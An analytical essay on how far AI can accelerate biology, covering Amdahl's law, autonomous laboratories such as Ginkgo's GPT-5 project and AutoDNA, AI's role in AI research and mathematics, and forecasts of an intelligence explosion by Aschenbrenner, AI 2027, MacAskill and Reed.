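Amdahl's law seems to rule out Amodei's prediction that AI will speed up biology tenfold. If AI thinks 100 times faster than people, a project can go ten times faster only if growing cells, waiting for mice and running trials currently take up no more than about 9% of its time, which is true of hardly any biology.

Amodei expects biologists to make ten times as many important discoveries each year, but he doesn't claim that each project would finish ten times sooner. Biologists could reach that rate by running more projects at once and choosing better ones.

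To predict how much AI will help a field, he asks about its "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much more the field would achieve if its researchers were smarter. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and a science can likewise be limited by things other than intelligence. In biology, he lists the speed of the physical world, a shortage of clean data, and the complexity of living things, which makes it hard to change one part of a cell without affecting the rest. Regulation and other human constraints become limits later, in clinical trials.

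He nevertheless thinks the returns are high, because a few discoveries account for much of the progress. He estimates that biologists make roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, and that these discoveries drive more than half of all progress. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck. Many, including CRISPR, could have been made years earlier. Many also started as small projects that few people believed in, so a lack of money probably didn't hold them back.

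These arguments are reasonable, but the evidence for each has another explanation. A scientist who makes one great discovery gets a bigger laboratory and the best students, which makes a second discovery more likely even if she is not unusually clever. The odd repeats in bacterial DNA were one of many oddities in 1987, and their importance is clear only in hindsight. Following up every oddity would have taken a lot of laboratory time. How much AI could have shortened the 25-year delay depends on whether it could have recognized that the repeats were important by reasoning alone.

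Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical about 100 years of progress in one year. He thinks experiments set a minimum time for each discovery, however many are made at once. If every major discovery takes four successive rounds of experiments, each lasting six months, then each discovery takes at least two years. A thousand teams could each make one in the same two years, if they had the laboratories and if no discovery depended on another. Amodei thinks that many, perhaps most, of the important discoveries are independent. Where one tool is needed to build the next, developing both would take four years.

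A commenter in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, objects that Amodei seems to assume, without giving a reason, that AI will stay only slightly cleverer than the best people for 5 to 10 years. Another reply points to a footnote in which Amodei accepts that powerful AI will probably build still more powerful AI, but expects the effect to be smaller than people imagine because extra intelligence helps less and less once other things are scarce. This is a good reason to think each round would still take six months, but it is less convincing as a reason to think four rounds would still be needed. A much cleverer system might need only two, and nobody knows the minimum.

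### More experiments at once, fewer rounds and simulation

Suppose a hypothetical project needs ten rounds of experiments, each with one week of thinking and two weeks in the laboratory, or 30 weeks in all. AI that thinks 100 times faster would cut this to about 20 weeks, nearly all of it laboratory time. Other changes could shorten the project further. A laboratory with enough equipment could run some rounds at the same time if they don't depend on each other, a better choice of experiments could make other rounds unnecessary, and a simulation could replace another.

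| Change | Laboratory rounds | Total time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 30 weeks | 1 |
| AI thinks 100 times faster | 10 | 20 weeks | 1.5 |
| It also runs independent experiments at once | 5 | 10 weeks | 3 |
| It also chooses experiments better | 3 | 6 weeks | 5 |
| It also replaces a round with simulation | 2 | 4 weeks | 7.5 |

Most of the gain comes from cutting the number of rounds, and little of it from faster thinking. Each cut has a price, however.

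Running more experiments at once costs money. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues at Ginkgo and OpenAI, reports that reagents and other supplies are the main costs of an autonomous laboratory, with staff a smaller share. Ten times as many experiments would then cost nearly ten times as much, even if AI labour were free. This is affordable for experiments in tiny drops of liquid, but less so for experiments on mice. Trials in patients are limited by how many people have the disease and are willing to take part.

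Software can already choose experiments well in narrow cases. *Self-driving laboratories to autonomously navigate the protein fitness landscape* (Rapp, Bremer and Romero, 2024) describes a system called SAMPLE, in which four software agents each proposed new versions of an enzyme, robots made and tested them, and each agent used its results to choose the next versions. All four agents found enzymes that tolerated temperatures at least 12 °C higher than the starting enzymes did. The task was narrow because the agents were improving one easily measured property and searching only among combinations of ready-made parts.

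Smith and colleagues had less success with a more general judge. In some rounds, they asked an AI model to act as a senior scientist and criticise GPT-5's experimental designs, then used its scores to decide which designs to run. The best results came from both high-scoring and low-scoring designs. Results also kept improving in two other rounds, where they picked designs without any scoring.

Simulation could in principle save the most time, because it needs no laboratory. Amodei cites AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as a sign of what is possible, and he hopes for simulations that predict how drugs will act in people. But AlphaFold learned from decades of measured protein shapes, and the quickest way to collect comparable data on patients would be to run many of the trials the simulation is meant to replace. A simulation that is right only some of the time is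 still useful for deciding which drugs to test first.

### What GPT-5 and Ginkgo's robots did

Autonomous laboratories give some idea of which limits matter in practice. In one of the largest projects so far, Smith and colleagues had GPT-5 improve cell-free protein synthesis, a method in which scientists break cells open and use the contents to make a protein from a piece of DNA. The reaction takes dozens of ingredients, and the best amounts are hard to predict.

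GPT-5 designed the mixtures, and a program rejected any that the robots could not make. The robots combined the ingredients in plastic plates with 384 wells and usually left the plates at 30 °C for 20 hours. The test protein is fluorescent, so they then measured how brightly each well glowed. GPT-5 read the results, wrote notes on them and designed the next round. It went through six rounds and 29,527 different mixtures in six months. The laboratory tried about 36,000, counting other tests.

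The best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the best published method ($698), and produced 27% more protein per litre. Michael Jewett, whose laboratory had set the previous record, called the result "a pretty big deal" in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*.

People did much of the work. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the programs that controlled the robots, and prepared and loaded the reagents. After the first round, GPT-5 noted that repeats of the same mixture gave very different results, and the staff changed several solutions so the robots could dispense them accurately. They bought new ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested, improved the cell extract and switched to a different piece of DNA. They also retested the best mixtures by hand. In Yellowstone Public Radio's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to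 run lab experiments* (2026), Ginkgo's founders said that people are still needed to supply the right questions and constraints.

Results jumped in the fourth round, but by then the staff had improved the extract and the DNA, and had also given GPT-5 internet access and the paper describing the record it was trying to beat. It is therefore hard to say how much of the improvement was due to GPT-5.

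Six rounds of 20-hour reactions add up to five days, or about 3% of the project's six months. Preparing materials, fixing problems and sharing the robots with other users probably took much more of the time, and the last three rounds needed only two months. A similar project could therefore become much faster before it reached the limit set by the chemistry. But Smith and colleagues had chosen a method that avoids waiting for cells to grow. With a two-week cell assay, the waiting alone would have taken 12 weeks over six rounds.

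The result was also narrow, because GPT-5 was improving the recipe for a single protein. Success was also unusually easy to measure, since the brightness of a well is about as clear a score as biology offers. When the researchers tried one of the improved mixtures on 12 other proteins, a standard test detected only six, and a more sensitive test detected nine. They think other proteins may need their own recipes.

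### What AutoDNA did

AutoDNA handles more varied work. A user types a request, such as a test for a particular piece of genetic material. One AI agent plans the procedure, another searches the scientific literature, and a third checks which reagents are in stock. A fourth writes the code for the instruments, and a fifth runs it and reports the results. If the results are disappointing, a sixth suggests why, and the planner tries again. For the genetic test, the agents worked out without being told that the tubes needed lids during heating, and the code-writing agent noticed that it had left out a step in which the robot fills the tubes.

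The Shanghai team published its results on AutoDNA, an AI lab, in *Nature* on 4 November 2026. According to Freedom Bunker's *China's New 'AutoDNA' AI Lab Needs Humans For Just Two Chores* (2026), AutoDNA operates more than 20 types of equipment, matched the yields of expert-designed DNA synthesis and ran concurrent procedures 3.2 times faster. The speedup comes from sharing equipment. For example, if two users need the heater, AutoDNA's agents can rewrite one procedure to use another instrument that heats. The lab can therefore complete more experiments in a day, but each reaction takes as long as before.

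In its longest demonstration, AutoDNA stored a sentence in DNA and read it back without an error. Wu and colleagues describe the 2025 version of the experiment, in which the sentence was 46 bytes long and the whole cycle took 163 hours, or about three and a half hours per character. The agents spread the sentence over 78 short DNA strands and needed 9,365 machine steps to write and read them. Nakamura (2026), in *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか*, gives 11,382 operations for the version in *Nature*. He adds that people still refill the reagents and maintain the machines, and that AutoDNA can run only particular experiments on equipment prepared for them.

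Refilling and maintenance are a small part of a scientist's job, so AutoDNA is probably closer to full automation than Ginkgo's laboratory was. But its tasks were well suited to automation, because chemists already knew how to make and read DNA, and the agents could check their work by comparing the sentence they read from the DNA with the one they had written. A biologist asking why tumour cells survive a drug has no known answer to check hers against.

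### Checking what the robots find

Berkeley's A-Lab makes new materials, which should be easier to automate than most of biology because it involves no living things. In 2023 its developers reported in *Nature* that it had made dozens of new materials by itself in a matter of days. Outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and the paper was later corrected, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*.

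The robots worked quickly, but experts still had to interpret what they had made. If an expert took a day to check each claim, she would need 40 days to check 40 new materials, longer than the robots took to make them. AI systems could help her, but for a material that nobody has seen before, they would also lack a known answer to check against.

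## What AI systems now do in AI research, mathematics and biology

As of late 2026, AI systems write most of the code at leading AI companies, prove new theorems and suggest drugs that work on cells in a dish. How close each field seems to automation depends on which part of its research one looks at and whose figures one trusts. Most figures for AI research come from the companies that sell the AI.

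### Four stages of research

The economists Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, divide research into generating a question, generating an idea, generating a design and testing it. For the biologist studying drug resistance, the idea was the pump, and a design would be something specific enough to test, such as a molecule that should block it. Agrawal and colleagues score a research team's productivity at each stage and multiply the four scores:

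ω = α · β · γ · δ

The scores are for questions (α), ideas (β), designs (γ) and testing (δ). Knowledge then grows at the rate ω · A · S, where A is the existing stock of knowledge and S is the number of scientists.

Because the scores multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the output. This looks much more hopeful than Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one part of a project soon stops helping. The difference arises because Amdahl's law counts time saved, while a better design increases what each test yields. If two in every 100 candidate molecules work, and AI raises that to six, the same laboratory will find three times as many working molecules without running any faster. However, a very low score at one stage pulls down the whole output.

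Agrawal and colleagues see AI mainly as a way to search through enormous numbers of possibilities, and in March 2026 they thought it could help most with generating designs. They assume, without trying to prove it, that people will remain better at judgement for roughly ten years, especially where data are scarce. They allow that AI might eventually match human judgement.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI report about themselves

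Anthropic says Claude led 26% of its AI research in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude at least collaborated (level 3 on Epoch AI's scale) in over 90% of the work.

According to Mint, Anthropic built this index from Slack messages and other internal records. The index may therefore miss work that nobody wrote about. It also measures a share of the work rather than of the progress, and a researcher who spends an afternoon choosing the right experiment may contribute more to progress than an agent that spends a month plotting the results.

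Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* also describes a study Anthropic published of its own workforce. In March 2026, AI agents at the company worked more hours than people for the first time. By August, the agents that employees direct were working six times as many hours as the employees. But agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for someone to give an instruction, make a decision or approve something. Without that waiting, an equally capable agent could do up to five times as much in the same session, though some of the waiting presumably happens while the employee is away.

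People also spend more of their time setting up, directing and supervising agents, which took up 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 and 22% in spring 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, reviewing code became the main constraint at Anthropic once Claude was writing so much of it.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for each workday of human labour. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices.

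The intern needs a lot of supervision. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. The success rates are therefore weak evidence of how well the intern does research whose quality is hard to judge.

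OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by phase of research. In January, most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August, agents were producing more in every phase, with large increases in technical help and in monitoring experiments. One of the teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments has stopped because agents now solve so many of these problems. High-level planning was still a minimal share of the output. That share may understate how much agents contribute to planning, because OpenAI measured output in tokens and a one-page plan can lead to thousands of pages of code. But OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

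### What outsiders have found

Outsiders can test some of these skills with public benchmarks. In CORE-Bench, a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce the results. Anthropic reports that models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had mastered the benchmark fifteen months later.

In PostTrainBench, a harder test, an AI system has to improve a small AI model by training it further, and researchers compare the result with versions that skilled people at AI companies produced. Jack Clark's *Automating AI Research* reports that the best AI systems scored 25% to 28% in April 2026, against 51% for the human versions. Better models have come out since.

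Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, doubts that AI can yet invent radical new ideas, but he thinks AI research rarely needs them. Researchers mostly make a system bigger, see what breaks, fix it and make it bigger again. He therefore puts the chance that an AI system could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. In terms of the four stages, he is betting that AI research can get by with a fairly low score for ideas. That seems reasonable as long as known methods keep producing steady progress, but riskier if they stop. Greenblatt's agents made little progress on an easily checked AI research task once most of the obvious improvements had been made.

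In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents on something closer to a whole project. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome. Two cases are a very small sample, and authors may be especially critical of work on a question they have spent months on. Still, we would expect these results if AI had become good at building and running experiments before it became good at deciding what they show.

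AI systems may be improving at those decisions too. Chan and colleagues cite studies in which AI was better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would work and which next steps were worth taking, though only in some situations. But they also report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

None of these tests measures how much AI research as a whole has sped up. The best outside estimate is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

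According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the estimate from Anthropic's own index of benchmarks was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other companies, the estimate fell to 1.4.

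METR is confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI. On the simplest reading, AI then accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without AI Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR's interviewees said that research still advances mainly through people working with AI, so most of AI's contribution is assistance.

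Employees who answered informal polls on Slack thought the latest model made them up to 12 times faster. METR gave these answers very little weight, but they could be right and still be consistent with its estimate. By Amdahl's law, if 46% of the work becomes 12 times faster, the whole becomes about 1.7 times faster.

METR's estimate has two major weaknesses. The benchmark tasks are easy to check, so they could exaggerate the improvement in messier work. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to take much of the analysis on trust. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal, arguing that revealing what drives the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster too. That reason is plausible, but the removal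 leaves METR's figure much harder to verify than a theorem.

### Mathematics

Many results in mathematics are as easy to check as those in AI research, but a new theorem rarely makes an AI model more capable. Progress in mathematics can therefore help show whether AI research is ahead because its results are easy to check or because developers care more about it.

AI has improved quickly at mathematics. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very difficult problems with known answers. When Epoch AI released the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. Epoch AI later corrected the problems and reduced the set to 43. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the new set and later solved the last problem that no AI had solved, as QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI then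 said that the tier could no longer distinguish between the best models.

Research mathematicians work on problems that nobody has solved, unlike FrontierMath problems, which all have known answers. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician, left behind hundreds of these unsolved problems. Clark describes a trial in which mathematicians directed a version of Google's Gemini to attempt about 700 Erdős problems. They got 13 solutions, and considered one of them mildly interesting to other mathematicians. The success rate was under 2%, although failed attempts waste little when a machine makes them.

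In October 2026, OpenAI published far more ambitious results in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. An unreleased model had written 722 manuscripts, including a claimed proof of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem, for one family of geometric objects. Many of the manuscripts come with Lean proofs, which a computer can check. OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors.

A manuscript without a Lean proof is only OpenAI's claim about its own model until experts have read it. If one mathematician checked the 722 manuscripts by hand at a rate of one a week, it would take about 14 years.

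### Whether checking or focus explains the order

In about 14 months, models went from failing almost all of the Tier 4 mathematics problems to solving almost all of them. If developers' focus alone decided which fields AI masters first, mathematics would be well behind AI research, because a proof of the Hodge conjecture doesn't help anyone train the next model. This progress suggests that how easily answers can be checked also matters a great deal.

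But developers have trained models on mathematics in much the same way as on coding, as Chan and colleagues note, and they also advertise their models' scores on it. Mathematics has therefore had both advantages, so we can't tell from AI's success there how much each one contributed.

Comparing tasks within AI research better separates the effect of developers' focus from the effect of how easily work can be checked. Developers would probably value an AI system that chooses good research directions even more than one that writes fast training code. Yet agents write most of the code and do very little of the high-level planning. Since developers want both, a lack of focus is a poor explanation for the gap. Ease of checking may explain it better, because developers can easily test whether code runs faster but may need a year to find out whether a research direction was wise. Training data could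 also contribute, since models have far more written code to learn from than recorded research decisions.

Developers' focus still matters, because someone has to turn an easily checked problem into training tasks. Developers have done this on a huge scale for mathematics and coding, but a field with reliable tests and no rich customers might wait years for it. The comparison mainly shows that effort alone isn't enough, even when a company is building for its own use.

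Clark raises the possibility that mathematics and computer science are unusual, so that AI's success in them is little evidence about other sciences. Biology is a good place to look for evidence because its problems range from data analysis that a computer can score in seconds to experiments that take months.

### AI scientists in biology

On 19 May 2026, *Nature* published papers on three AI systems that do scientific research, each written by the system's developer. The blog post *Five Things (May 23, 2026)* (2026) summarises the papers and the criticism that *Nature* published alongside them. Two of the systems, Google's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin, first appeared in 2025, so current models could probably do more than the papers show.

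The third system, Google DeepMind's ERA, writes software for analysing scientific data. A language model proposes many versions of a program, and the system searches for those that score best. ERA found 40 new methods for analysing measurements of single cells that beat the best human methods on a public leaderboard. It also produced 14 models that forecast Covid hospital admissions better than the combined forecast that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses.

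ERA is evidence that AI's success isn't confined to mathematics and computer science. It succeeded on problems from biology and medicine, which earn AI developers very little compared with coding, but a computer can score each attempt. This fits the view that AI's success depends more on how easily results can be checked than on the subject.

Some of Co-Scientist's agents propose hypotheses, while others criticise and rank them. In one project, it helped identify existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and some of these worked on cells in a dish. In another, it took a few days to reach a hypothesis about antibiotic resistance that a team at Imperial College London had developed over a decade but not yet published.

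The comparison between days and a decade is less impressive than it sounds. The Imperial team also did experiments during those years and knew by the end that the hypothesis was good, whereas Co-Scientist had only proposed it. The team's earlier papers could also have given the system useful hints. But a short list that includes the right hypothesis could still save years for a biologist choosing what to test next.

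Robin covers more of the research process. FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation, used it to look for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin proposed helping cells at the back of the eye swallow more of the debris that builds up around them. It then suggested ripasudil, a drug doctors already use but nobody had proposed for this disease. The drug had the intended effect on cells in a dish. Robin next proposed measuring how the drug changed gene activity, and the results pointed to the gene ABCA1 as a possible new target.

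According to *Five Things (May 23, 2026)*, Robin produced all the hypotheses, choices of experiment, data analyses and main figures in the paper. People carried out the laboratory work, and Robin did the rest of the cycle from hypothesis to test and back. Nobody yet knows whether ripasudil helps patients with the disease, and finding out would require clinical trials.

*The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies* (Swanson et al., 2025) describes AI agents that hold meetings like a research group. One agent acts as the head of the laboratory and others act as specialists, while a human researcher gives occasional guidance. The agents chose existing protein-design software, built a procedure from it and designed 92 nanobodies (small antibody fragments) against newer variants of the Covid virus. In laboratory tests, two of the nanobodies bound better to a newer variant and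 still bound strongly to the original virus. This yield of about 2% is useful when a laboratory can test all 92 designs.

*The Automation of Science* (King et al., 2009) describes Adam, a robot that automated almost the whole research cycle in one narrow area of biology, long before today's language models. Adam studied which yeast genes carry the instructions for particular enzymes. Its software used a model of the yeast's chemistry to form hypotheses and choose experiments. Robotic equipment then grew yeast strains with the relevant genes missing and measured their growth, and the software used the results to update its hypotheses. The researchers confirmed Adam's conclusions by hand.

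Adam makes it hard to argue that biology by its nature must be automated after AI research. But Adam worked on yeast, which grows quickly and cheaply. Its growth is easy to measure, and biologists had already recorded much of its chemistry in a form software could use. The same approach wouldn't work for the biologist with the surviving tumour cells, because nobody has a comparable model of a human tumour.

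Some models are trained directly on biological data. Evo 2, for example, has 40 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and learned from 9 trillion letters of DNA. Such models have sometimes disappointed. *Five Things (May 23, 2026)* cites a 2025 study that compared seven DNA models with models of the same design that had not first been trained on large collections of genomes. On many of the 52 tasks, the models without that earlier training did as well or better. DNA contains long repetitive stretches, and the parts that matter can be far apart, so a method that works well for text may need changing. If so, more computing power alone won't improve AI in biology as quickly as it did in mathematics.

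### The enzyme dispute

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). A research group in Copenhagen disputed how much Claude had contributed, saying it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude (The New York Times, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*).

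Both accounts could be partly true. Claude might have contributed a useful analysis to a discovery that the Copenhagen group had mostly made. In that case, people supplied the question and much of the idea, and the announcement is evidence of assistance. If Claude had proposed something important that the group hadn't considered, the case for automation would be stronger.

Laboratory tests can show whether an enzyme does what the researchers claim, but not who thought of it. To judge that, outsiders would need to know what the group told Claude and what Claude added. Co-Scientist's antibiotic-resistance hypothesis raises a similar problem. As scientists share more unpublished work with AI systems, it will become harder to tell an independent discovery from a good summary of what the user already knew.

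### Which stages have moved

The table compares the three fields using Agrawal and colleagues' stages. "Self-reported" means the source is the company or team that built the system.

| Stage | AI research | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | People set the priorities (self-reported by OpenAI) | People posed the Erdős and FrontierMath problems | People chose the diseases for Robin and Co-Scientist |
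| Idea | AI finds many small improvements, but struggles when work needs new ideas | AI finds new proofs, only some of them machine-checked (self-reported by OpenAI) | AI proposes drugs and mechanisms, and some work in cells (self-reported, in *Nature*) |
| Design | AI writes most of the code (self-reported by several companies) | Hardly a separate stage, because the proof is both the idea and the design | AI designs proteins, of which a few improve on existing ones (self-reported, in *Nature*) |
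| Testing | AI runs and monitors experiments, with frequent human help (self-reported by OpenAI) | Proof assistants check formal proofs in minutes, and people read the others | People and robots do the experiments, which take days to months |

In AI research and biology, AI has changed design the most, much as Agrawal and colleagues expected. In mathematics, it has made the most progress with ideas, probably because a proof assistant can immediately check whether a proof is valid. Biology differs most from the other two fields in testing.

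In AI research, mathematics and biology, AI has changed how people choose questions less than any other part of research. This is some evidence that AI will not automate the sciences one at a time. For example, AI might do most of the design work in biology while people still decide what AI researchers should work on.

AI can already review papers fairly well, which is one reason to expect it to improve at the remaining judgements. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which *Five Things (May 23, 2026)* summarises, 45 scientists rated human and AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They rated GPT-5.2 higher on overall quality than the best-rated human reviewer. The AI reviewers raised more significant points, but more of their points were wrong. They were good at checking methods and code but poor at judging a paper in the context of its field,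 which is much of what a scientist needs to choose a question.

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett worry that scientists are adopting AI too uncritically. In a comment published with the May papers in *Nature*, they cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers, which concluded that AI seems to lead scientists towards the same solutions to known problems. AI may not be the cause, because scientists who use it may prefer well-studied problems with plenty of data. But if AI is the cause, it could raise the scores for ideas and designs while lowering the score for questions.

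Messeri and Crockett also point out that young scientists learn to judge results partly by cleaning data and reading papers, which are among the first tasks AI takes over. A biologist who has never cleaned a dataset may not notice when an AI system has removed interesting data.

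## Whether automating AI research would quickly automate other sciences

No company has fully automated AI research, so nobody can yet observe how soon the other sciences would follow. People who expect them to follow quickly usually rely on some version of this argument:

1. AI systems will soon be able to do all the work of AI researchers.
2. Millions of copies of these systems will rapidly build better ones, including systems that learn unfamiliar tasks from much less data.
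3. The better systems will learn the intellectual work of every other field, including biology.
4. They will also learn to control robots well enough to do the physical work.
5. AI will therefore automate the other sciences soon after it automates AI research.

The argument is about a lag in skill. Someone could accept all of it and still expect new medicines to arrive slowly.

### Who makes the argument

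Leopold Aschenbrenner made one of the best-known arguments that automating AI research would quickly automate other sciences in 2024. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of *Situational Awareness*, he considers the objection that biology needs laboratory work and human trials. He replies that AI only has to automate AI research, which people can do entirely on computers. He expects the equivalent of 100 million automated researchers to make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. If the first of these systems can't do some other kinds of intellectual work, he thinks automated AI research will quickly fix that. He expects robotics to come next, after which a billion AI scientists and engineers would do a century of research in a few years.

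Aschenbrenner discusses at length whether a shortage of computing power would slow down AI research. He says very little about why skill at AI research would lead so quickly to skill at everything else, the step that matters most for biology.

*Takeoff Forecast*, part of AI 2027 (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), estimates how long it would take to get from an AI system that is vastly better than the best human AI researchers to superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than the best people at every intellectual task. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that people working without AI's help, on a fixed supply of chips, would need 95 years. But AI would speed up software progress 250-fold at the start of this period and 2,000-fold at the end. At the lower speed, 95 years of work takes about four and a half months, and at the higher speed, 17 days. Their simulation, in which the speed rises gradually,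 gives a median of about two months.

Roughly two-fifths of the gap comes from having to master every field instead of only AI research. Kokotajlo and Lifland keep this part from being larger because they think many AI research skills will transfer to other fields, especially if developers design the training to teach general skills. They offer this as an intuition and say the whole forecast depends heavily on intuition. Their 80% range for the two months runs from about four days to more than 100 years, so it is compatible with almost any view about biology.

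MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* depends less on transfer. They calculate that total research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over ten years to produce a century's worth of technological progress. In their conservative scenario, AI's research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches that of human researchers. They then suppose that slow experiments and scarce equipment raise the necessary growth to 10,000-fold, which is still a thousand times less than the conservative scenario provides.

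The allowance for experiments is a guess, though. If a laboratory can't use more thinking without more equipment, even ten million times as much thinking might add very little.

Their conclusion is also about the average across all fields. They point out that the world could see a century of progress in a decade with none in medicine, if fields such as mathematics and computer science moved fast enough. One can therefore accept their forecast and still expect biology to lag by many years. They do expect medicine to advance, however. They think AI could find new results in old data, spend the equivalent of millions of years planning the most useful experiments, and direct people to run more of them until robots could take over.

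### What has happened to the forecasts

The early parts of these forecasts look reasonable so far. In his slower timetable, Aschenbrenner expected AI to speed up AI research by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026 or 2027, and tenfold in 2028 or 2029. AI 2027 forecast a speed-up of 1.5 times in early 2026. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are now improving about 1.9 times as fast as before, mostly because of AI. This is roughly in line with both forecasts, though it covers only one company.

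The AI 2027 team revised its model in December 2025. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts that AI will fully automate coding about three to five years later than the earlier model predicted, in large part because the team now expects AI to speed up AI research less before it can fully automate coding.

In *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Lifland gave the team's personal forecasts. When AI 2027 came out, Daniel Kokotajlo, its lead author, saw a 50% chance that AI would beat top human experts at practically all intellectual tasks by 2028. He has moved that date to 2030, though he still gives a 20% chance of it happening by the end of 2027. Lifland's date is 2035. He said both might move their dates slightly earlier, because Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's revenue growth had impressed them since their last official update.

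Lifland also now expects superintelligence to arrive two years after AI automates coding, up from about one year in the original forecast. He gives about a one in five chance that it takes ten years or more. He expects AI to beat top experts at practically all intellectual work, including the intellectual side of biology, 1.25 years after it automates coding. Since AI will probably automate coding before the rest of AI research, he seems to expect AI's skill at biology to lag its skill at AI research by about a year or less.

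These revisions are mostly about when AI will automate AI research. They provide little evidence about whether skill will then carry over to biology, because no AI system has got far enough to test that.

### Reed's reply

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) accepts that AI may soon automate AI research. But he doesn't think a data centre full of AI researchers, cut off from the rest of the economy, could work out how to cure Alzheimer's disease. His title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. He argues that an isolated AI could keep improving its test scores without getting much better at anything outside the tests.

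The same AI model can outscore law graduates on the bar exam and lose at noughts and crosses, which suggests to him that models get good at whatever they practise. He sees little sign of a general intelligence that raises every skill together. He also notes that developers still add many skills one at a time. According to Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, an engineer spends about a week on each environment to fix one failure in a leading model.

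Reed then argues that for most jobs nobody has the material that a model would need to practise on. Programmers are an exception because they publish the code itself, while people in most other jobs have published only descriptions and advice. Learning a job from these is like learning chess from commentary without seeing any games. He guesses that if the Internet had never existed, AI developers would have needed tens of billions of hours of human labour to make up for its absence in teaching AI to code, and he thinks most other jobs are in that position now.

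Automated AI researchers could try to build systems that need less data. Reed isn't convinced that developers have made much progress on this, because he thinks most past gains in efficiency came from better data. His more basic objection is that a system can't learn a task from examples if there are none, even if it learns a thousand times more from each example.

He doesn't think simulations can fill the gap either. Without access to the real task, the automated researchers couldn't tell whether practising in a simulation had made their system any better. Even in programming, the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on the SWE-bench test. Some information also doesn't exist until people act, an idea he credits to the economist Friedrich Hayek. For example, no simulation can include what customers will want from a new product,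 because they haven't decided yet.

An AI system might also be deployed with little knowledge of a job and learn it quickly by doing it. Reed doubts that automated researchers could perfect this kind of learning without a wide variety of real problems to test it on. He concludes that AI will gain most other skills only as people use it throughout the economy, a slow and expensive process.

The philosopher Toby Ord has a similar doubt in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He points out that an AI system could make unlimited progress on one measure, such as how efficiently it uses computing power, and still not surpass people in every field. Much of AI's recent progress has come from tasks that a computer can score, and he thinks performance might stop improving in fields that have no such tasks.

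### How well the reply works for biology

Most of Reed's examples are jobs such as raising money from investors, negotiating with an armed group or becoming president. Biology differs from these jobs in ways that weaken some parts of his argument.

Biologists have published much of their data as well as descriptions of their work. A model can train on decades of measured protein structures, trillions of letters of DNA and the results of disabling thousands of genes. In these areas, biology has public training data somewhat like the code that programmers have put online.

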